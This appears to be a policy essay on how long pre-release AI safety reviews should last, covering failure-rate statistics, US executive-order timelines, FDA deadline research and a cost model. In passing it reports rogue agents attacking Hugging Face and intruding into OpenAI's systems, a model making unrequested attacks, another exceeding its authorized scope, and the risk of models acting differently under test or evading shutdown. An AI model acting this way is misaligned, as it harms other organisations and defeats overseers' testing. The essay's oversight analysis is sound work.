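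Even the final report had limits, which METR stated. Its transcripts covered just over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on their message board. The investigators found no sign that agents had deleted records, but could not rule it out. They did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, and Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some facts remained undisclosed.

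Six weeks isn't a typical figure, because an ordinary review would rarely involve about 1,200 agents working together. But these investigators had advantages that a pre-release reviewer would lack, since they knew that something had gone wrong, roughly when, and which messages to search for.

### How many clean runs are enough

Testers who see no failures can calculate how high the true failure rate might still be. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is very close to 3/*n* when the rate is small. A tester who sees 300 clean runs can say with 95% confidence that the model fails in no more than about 1% of runs like those.

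If each run takes 16 hours of machine time, which is different from the human working time that METR measures, one machine could complete 45 runs in 30 days. Completing more in that time would require running some in parallel.

| Highest failure rate to allow for | Clean runs needed | Runs in parallel to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 67 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 666 |
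| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 6,658 |

A developer could easily supply enough computing for 67 parallel runs, and probably for 6,658. A tester with ordinary access might struggle to run even 67. Axios reports that researchers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. OpenAI raised the Hugging Face investigators' limit tenfold between their first and last visits, to 400 million tokens a minute, which suggests that developers can remove this obstacle when they choose.

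Checking the runs may be harder. If a person spent ten minutes on each, 2,995 runs would take about 500 hours, or three weeks for four full-time reviewers. The 299,572 runs would take almost 50,000 hours. Software could do most of the checking, but only if it reliably recognized failures. If it caught 80% of failures, the testers would need about 3,744 apparently clean runs to support the limit of 1 in 1,000.

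The table's figures also apply only if no run fails. If one run failed, the testers would need about 4,740 runs in total to support the same limit of 1 failure in 1,000 runs. That limit is also loose for a popular product. If customers ran the model a million times a day, up to 1,000 daily failures would be within the limit. Whether that was tolerable would depend on how serious the failures were, since a failure could be anything from a badly formatted spreadsheet to an attack on another company.

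These bounds hold only if the runs are independent, and repeated runs of the same task often aren't. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Dangerous failures could follow the same pattern. Suppose a tester spreads the 2,995 runs over 100 tasks, or about 30 runs per task. If each task either always triggers the failure or never does, the runs provide only 100 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 3% instead of 0.1%.

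The tasks must also resemble real use. A tester may give the model well-defined assignments, while customers give it vague ones and access to their email. Criminals will search for requests that make a safeguard fail and can reuse any they find, so the average failure rate on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how often they will succeed. The bound also fails if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

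### When a short review could be enough

Testers may be able to do much of this work faster, or before the 30 days begin. They could automate more of it, start on earlier versions of the model, and reuse evidence from models they have already assessed. If these methods worked well, a short review would only need to confirm what testers already had good reason to believe.

Automation is already common. OpenAI said its evaluation before GPT-5.6's general release was its most extensive yet, combining human red-teaming with large-scale automated testing. Automation helps most when a computer can check the result, such as whether a program works. It can also find a dangerous ability quickly, because it can search thousands of prompts for a way past a safeguard. It helps less when someone has to interpret what the model did, as the Hugging Face investigators discovered. They thought a careful person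 with enough time would have avoided most of their AI agents' mistakes, but that no human team could have read so much in the time available.

Starting earlier gives testers more time without delaying the release. METR received a first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1, six days before the launch. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wants outside testing during training because a badly behaved model could do harm before its developer releases it. But a model can change a great deal in its last weeks of development, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Testers could repeat a sample of their early tests on the final version, and would have to redo the rest if the results differed noticeably.

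Reusing evidence saves the most time. When METR spent two weeks evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to let AI speed up AI research more than tenfold, or let a model survive on its own while evading shutdown. It therefore mainly checked whether the new model was a small improvement. The model's estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, an increase that fitted the existing trend.

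METR then extended the trend by six months on pessimistic assumptions and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours, and judged that even 20 hours would be too little for either danger. This comes close to a small safety case, with a stated claim, reasoning and assumptions. Several of the assumptions relied on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify, for instance that OpenAI had not suppressed the model's relevant abilities. The argument also did not cover biological weapons or other misuse.

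Within six months of METR's forecast, a model had passed its worst case. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This doesn't refute the forecast, which was for OpenAI's models, but a standards body would have to assess every developer's models. METR could not tell whether the model had also passed 20 hours, because its tasks don't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

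METR's reassuring conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol that June also rested partly on the long-term trend. The conclusion was probably right. But before reusing old results, an assessor mainly needs to know whether the new model has broken the trend, and the trend itself is weak evidence that it hasn't.

Evidence from an earlier model is more reliable when it shows danger than when it shows safety. If last year's model could help a beginner grow a virus, this year's more capable one probably can too, and a few days of testing may be enough to confirm it. A finding that last year's model could not help is much weaker evidence about a stronger successor. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest basic access for minor updates and much deeper access for models that may have made a large jump in capability. For a minor update, a week or two could be enough if the earlier model had a sound safety case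 and the existing tests were still hard enough to reveal an improvement.

A 30-day review of a model that may be much more capable would have to come at the end of a longer process. A developer that wants to show its model gives beginners little help in the laboratory could start a trial with an early version at least two months before submitting the final one. The assessors could then spend the 30 days checking the trial's data and testing whether the final version gives better laboratory advice than the version participants used.

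## How to set the review period and what happens when it ends

A developer that starts its laboratory trial early still needs to know how long the final review will last. Hassabis's "up to 30 days" limits how much time assessors can ask for but doesn't guarantee them any. A guarantee would need wording such as "at least 20 business days, starting when the assessors have working access to the final model", and a rule for what happens if they haven't finished by then.

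### Where the 30 days came from

The 30-day figure was in US policy six weeks before Hassabis published his essay. The White House's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary testing framework that would let developers give the government access to any model above its cyber threshold "for a period of up to 30 days".

On May 21, Trump called off a signing ceremony for a stricter version of the order over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". According to The Next Web, that draft contained a mandatory 90-day review. Tech Jacks Solutions, a less established outlet, says OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted 14 days, which the White House has not confirmed. If both reports are right, the final review period fell between the two positions. There is no sign that anyone based it on how long the tests take.

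The order counts the 30 days back from the date on which the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which may be well before the public launch. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps: government access, a narrow release to partners selected with the government, and a broad release. Suppose a developer gave the government access on March 1, partners on March 31 and the public on April 30. Officials would have 60 days before the public launch, but only 30 before outsiders could use the model. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, 2026) treats the 30 days as the time before public release, which in this example would give officials 30 days before the public launch instead of 60. A standards body could avoid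 the confusion by requiring the review to end before anyone outside the developer, apart from the assessors, gets the model.

The agencies finished the framework in August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models, doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national-security risk, and spreads the review among officials from several offices. Officials also urged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing later makes the results more accurate but leaves the developer less time to fix any problems. The White House had not published the framework by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

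The order has no rule for what happens when the 30 days end, when a model fails, or when a developer disagrees with the result. It also gives developers no right they could enforce in court. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-5.6 to a small group on June 26 at the government's request, and the administration's "green light" for a broad launch came on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). During those 12 days, no published rule set how long OpenAI would have to wait.

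The Center, a liberal think tank, says this is effectively licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the conservative Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion.

### How the clock could run

A body that could write its own rules would have at least six ways to set the period.

| Design | When the developer may release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | On a set day, such as day 30 | Assessors must stop even if a key test broke on day 29 |
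| Pausable clock | After 30 days of usable testing time | Either side can invent reasons for a pause |
| Tiers by risk | After a week or several months, depending on the model | Someone has to sort the models before testing them fully |
| Stated evidence | When the developer has met a list of requirements | The review may have no end date |
| Staged release | To a few users first, then to more | Harm can begin at the first stage |
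| Review before internal use | As in any of the above, but employees must wait too | It slows research, including safety research |

A fixed period is the easiest to plan around, but a developer can gain by handing over a working model late. Pausing the clock removes that advantage. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can extend its target date by three months when a company submits a major amendment to a drug application. For AI, the clock could stop whenever the developer owed the assessors access, documents or computing time. If the developer replaced the model on day 25, the affected tests would start again. The assessors should have to give a written reason for each pause and should get only one pause for their own mistakes. Otherwise, they could extend any review indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more documents.

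Tiered review periods would save the most time for models that need little scrutiny. Assessors could run quick tests in the first few days and then assign the model to a short or long review. Doubtful cases should start in the long review. Switching to the short one later delays the model by a few days, but assessors who start with the short one might discover on day seven that the model needed a two-month trial.

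Requiring stated evidence fits the logic of a safety case, but an assessor can always think of one more test. The body should therefore fix the list of required evidence when the developer submits the model, and add to it only if a result reveals an unexpected danger.

Staged release works best against misuse by many small users, because the developer can monitor how well the safeguards work and withdraw access if needed. It can't work for open weights, because the developer can't recall them once they are published. It also does little to prevent harm that a model causes before any customer has access to it, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

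Axios reports that the government's framework would limit employees' access during the 30 days and require secure storage and detailed logs. Limits that begin only when the developer submits the model would not cover what employees did with it in earlier months. A short screening before wide internal use would cover more of the risk, and a small group could keep using the model in isolation so that safety work could continue.

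A sensible combination of these designs would sort models into two tiers, let the review clock pause in both, require a list of evidence in the upper tier, and screen upper-tier models before employees use them widely.

### Five launches in 16 weeks

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how quickly reviews would pile up. The table uses launch dates from Anthropic's system card and reports by the ARC Prize Foundation, 9to5Mac, Reuters and ASCII.jp, and assumes a full 30-day review for each model.

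| Model | Review would start | Launch | Days since previous launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | May 10 | June 9 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | June 24 | July 24 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2 | September 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | August 23 | September 22 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | August 29 | September 28 | 6 |

Through July, one team could have reviewed each launch in turn. At the end of August, it would have had three models to review at once. If it had finished each review before starting the next, Opus 5.5 would have come out on October 1, nine days late, and Sonnet 5.5 on October 31, 33 days late. These delays count only one developer's models, and the body would review models from several.

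Only some new models need a full review. The body could run a short, standard set of tests on every changed model, and do a full review if a score for a dangerous ability rose by more than the normal variation between runs. It could also do one if the developer had weakened a safeguard, given the model new tools or let it work unsupervised for longer. Version numbers are a poor guide to which models need a full review because developers choose them partly for marketing. Fable 5.1, for example, may not be a smaller change than Opus 5.5.

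Each update should be compared with the last version that had a full review. Suppose a rise of five points triggers a new review, and a developer releases five updates that each add four points. If each update were compared only with the one before it, none would trigger a review, although the model would have gained 20 points. Urgent repairs need an exception. A developer that finds a flaw in a safeguard should be able to fix it the same day and let the assessors test the repair afterwards.

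### What deadlines did to drug review

US drug approval has the longest record of how deadlines affect a safety reviewer. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that help the FDA hire reviewers, and the FDA sets a target date for each decision. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* lists the targets as 10 months for a standard drug and six for a priority one. Since 2012, the review period for drugs with a new active ingredient has started only after a 60-day filing check, so a standard review of those drugs takes about 12 months from submission and a priority review about eight.

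The FDA aims to meet these targets for 90% of applications. No law requires it to, but Congress has to renew the fee program every five years, after the FDA has negotiated its targets with the industry, and an agency that often missed them would face a difficult negotiation. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The fees pay for a decision by a certain date, and that decision may be a refusal.

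In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Examples included the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, Carpenter argued that the deadlines were "kind of stand-ins for pressure" to approve. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, replied that the agency wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse.

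The FDA also said it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times are a small and perhaps unusual comparison group.

Carpenter then admitted errors in the data but insisted that the FDA's own records contained some too. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That 15% is only about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few of them could noticeably change the gap between the two rates.

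*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a larger follow-up, again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. It suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion. FDA economists challenged that analysis in turn (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, *Time Enough for Safety*). Another possible explanation is that reviewers use all the available time on the drugs they doubt most. Those drugs would have more safety problems on average even if nobody rushed.

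*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found a similar pattern without any official deadline. Drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, apparently because regulators want to finish pending work first. The US surge, in data from 1980 to 2016, did not come from the formal target dates. Drugs approved in these surges are associated with more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators rushed most.

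Removing the deadline might therefore not end the rush. The FDA told reporters that almost 40% of its approvals came in December until the 1992 law, after which they spread out more. Giving each drug its own deadline may have been better than having all drugs share an informal one. A standards body could likewise space out its deadlines and avoid the end of the year. The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a brief on the same research, suggests a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved in busy periods get a second review before final approval. With three Anthropic models under review at once, the standards body would have had good reason to use a holding tank.

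Drug reviewers get most of a year to read evidence that companies have spent several years gathering. Under Hassabis's plan, AI assessors would have a month and would have to produce much of the evidence themselves. Drug review therefore offers little evidence on whether 30 days is the right length, though it is better evidence of how people behave as any deadline approaches.

Even a long review misses some dangers. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a fast route between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a new warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the fast route caused the problems. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after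 84 days, so an AI body that took as long to learn about problems would mostly find them in models few people still used.

### What the best length depends on

A simple cost model shows which facts matter most. Let a review last *t* days, and define four other quantities:

- *c* is the cost of each day's delay, including what users lose by waiting.
- *q* is the chance that the model has a serious flaw.
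- *H* is the harm the flaw would cause after release.
- *k* is the detection rate. If testing finds and fixes flaws at a steady rate, the chance that a flaw is still there after *t* days is *e*^(−*kt*).

The expected total cost is then

*ct* + *qHe*^(−*kt*)

Each extra day adds *c* to the cost of delay and removes about *kqHe*^(−*kt*) of expected harm. Testing is worth continuing until the two amounts are equal. Solving for *t* at that point gives the best length:

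*t** = (1/*k*) ln(*kqH*/*c*)

If *kqH* is less than *c*, even the first day costs more than it saves, and the model recommends no review.

The table assumes a 5% chance of a serious flaw and a delay cost of $20 million a day. These values are illustrative because nobody has measured them. At a detection rate of 1/30 a day, assessors find 63% of flaws within 30 days, and at 1/10 a day they find 95%. The columns for 14, 30 and 90 days match the periods in the reports about the executive order.

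| Harm and detection rate | Best length | Cost at 14 days | Cost at 30 days | Cost at 90 days | Cost at best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion, 1/30 | 43 days | $1.85 billion | $1.52 billion | $1.92 billion | $1.46 billion |
| $500 billion, 1/30 | 112 days | $15.96 billion | $9.80 billion | $3.04 billion | $2.84 billion |
| $50 billion, 1/10 | 25 days | $0.90 billion | $0.72 billion | $1.80 billion | $0.71 billion |

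A review that is too short can be a far more expensive mistake than one that is too long. With slow detection and $50 billion at stake, a 30-day review costs only about $60 million more than a 43-day one. With $500 billion at stake, it costs almost $7 billion more than a 112-day one. If the body had to choose between 30 and 90 days without knowing which harm it faced, 90 would be cheaper as long as the larger figure had at least a 6% chance of being correct. Tiers would reduce the need for such guesses.

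Better testing is worth more than a better choice of date. Tripling the detection rate shortens the best review period from 43 days to 25 and saves about $750 million on a single review, more than twice the body's illustrative annual budget of $300 million.

The formula also suggests why a developer would choose a shorter review than the public would want. Suppose the developer expected to pay only $5 billion of the $50 billion, because the rest would fall on other people. With slow detection, the developer's best review length would then be zero.

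Among other simplifications, the formula assumes that enough testing will find any flaw, but some flaws may appear only in real use. If half the flaws were impossible to find before release, the best review period in the $50 billion case would fall from 43 days to 22, because extra testing would achieve less, even though the AI model would be more dangerous to release. The body should then ask whether the AI model should be released at all, which the formula can't determine.

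The detection rate probably also falls over time, since testers find the easy flaws first. The cost of delay may rise if a rival launches during the review, or if defenders need the new model to repair their software. The formula leaves out harm inside the developer during the review and any chance of limiting harm after release. It also treats a 5% chance of losing $50 billion as equal to a certain loss of $2.5 billion, though a government might reasonably pay more than $2.5 billion to avoid that risk.

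### When the time runs out

Suppose a 30-day review period ends before the assessors have finished. If developers may release the model anyway, as in OpenAI's plan for CAISI, a developer that expects bad results has a reason to answer questions slowly. If developers must wait, the assessors have less reason to hurry, and an official who dislikes a developer can block its model by doing nothing.

Drug review suggests that a model's release could wait until its review is finished without being delayed indefinitely. When the FDA misses a target date, the drug stays off the market, yet the agency met its targets at very high rates for more than a decade before the misses described in the Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal*. Public targets and the next fee negotiation apparently gave the agency enough reason to finish its reviews on time.

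For AI, the default when the review period ends could depend on the tier. A minor update would go ahead if the assessors ran out of time. A model in the upper tier would wait, but the supervisor would have 15 days to publish a decision with reasons. The statute would have to require that decision so that a court could enforce it. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that people harmed by an agency's delay can sue to compel a specific action that the law requires, but courts dismiss the suit if Congress left the action to the agency's discretion. Under such a statute, a judge could order the supervisor to decide, but not to approve the model.

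When a model fails its review, the reviewers should state which claim failed and what would change the result. The FDA does something similar when it declines to approve a drug application in its present form, sending a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. It sent 14 of these letters in the first half of 2022 and approved 19 novel drugs in the same period, so refusals were common. An AI developer could fix the fault and return for a shorter review, which would repeat the affected tests and a sample of the others in case the fix had broken something else. It could also release the model without the ability that caused the failure.

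An inconclusive result is harder, and the right response depends on the cause:

- If the developer withheld something the assessors needed, the model should wait until they have it.
- If the assessors' own equipment failed, they should get one short extension before the supervisor decides on the evidence available.
- If no existing test can settle the question, as with METR's attempts to measure very long software tasks, another month may not help. A staged release with close monitoring could be reasonable where the developer can still withdraw the model. Where it can't, as with open weights, the model should wait for a better test.

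Appeals have to be quick because the model stays off the market during an appeal. A second team could repeat the disputed test within ten days, without knowing the first team's result. The developer could then appeal to the supervisor and finally to a court. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and judicial review for any government restriction on a model, and possibly a power for Congress to override the restriction.

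Developers will find it harder to appeal the result of a secret test, but experts with security clearance could examine the disputed test on their behalf. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but asks the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence it applies.

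If only developers can appeal, the body's staff will learn that only refusals are appealed. Over time, that could make them lenient even if none of them mean to be. An assessor who disagrees with an approval should therefore be able to ask for a second opinion before the release.

### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI made two decisions in 2026 that a standards body might one day make or at least check. On August 7 it announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the model as Critical on September 1. Two days later the company began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, first to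 a limited set of organizations.

The 27 days between the warning and the release are close to Hassabis's 30. But OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose the safeguards and decided when they were good enough. The UK AI Security Institute's finding about Astra's unrequested attacks became public only on September 28, 25 days after the rollout began, so until then customers and legislators couldn't use it to judge whether OpenAI should have waited. A standards body could require that at least a summary of outside findings be published by the release date.

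Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes the opposite outcome for the next version. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that a developer can hold back a valuable product for safety reasons without being legally required to, but weaker evidence that developers usually will. OpenAI had just had a summer of embarrassing incidents and might have decided differently in a quieter year. A rival with the same test result could have released its model, and OpenAI could reverse its decision without showing anyone what had improved.

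### Who decides that the protocol works

Hassabis does not say who would decide that the protocol is ready to become compulsory, and each possible decision-maker has a stake in the decision. The standards body would gain power by declaring it ready. Developers that prefer voluntary review could keep asking for more proof, while the largest developers might favor compulsory review if they thought smaller rivals would struggle to comply. The supervisor has less at stake commercially but may follow the president's wishes.

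The June order can't supply the legal authority because it disclaims mandatory licensing. Several bills in Congress would require measures such as evaluation before deployment, but none had become law as of late November 2026, according to Tam's guide to frontier AI law, *United States*. Congress could pass the compulsory rule now but have it take effect only once the protocol meets a test written into the statute.

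That test could use planted flaws. An independent team would prepare, say, 20 models with hidden dangerous abilities or behavior, mix them with ordinary ones, and give the assessors 30 days with each. If the assessors found 13 of the 20, their detection rate would be 65% in 30 days, which is close to the rate of 1/30 a day in the cost model. With only 20 flawed models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 85%, so the trial would need more models or several rounds. The ordinary models would show how often the assessors raised false alarms. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score would be necessary but not sufficient.

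CAISI could run the trial, since it is neither the body under test nor a developer. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that CAISI lead evaluation and that each agency's job be defined in statute. The order instead leaves CAISI's parent institute in a supporting role. If CAISI also became the supervisor, a separate group should check its verdict, because a supervisor that had approved the protocol would be reluctant to announce that the protocol had failed.

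Waiting for a perfect protocol also has drawbacks. War on the Rocks argues that each unpredictable pause in access to American models pushes customers toward cheaper Chinese ones. A compulsory review with a known end could well disrupt customers less than a voluntary one that ends whenever officials are satisfied. Congress could therefore set a date, perhaps 18 months after the body opens, on which the assessment becomes compulsory unless the supervisor publishes a finding that the protocol failed its trial. After such a finding, the body would have six months to correct the protocol and repeat the trial.
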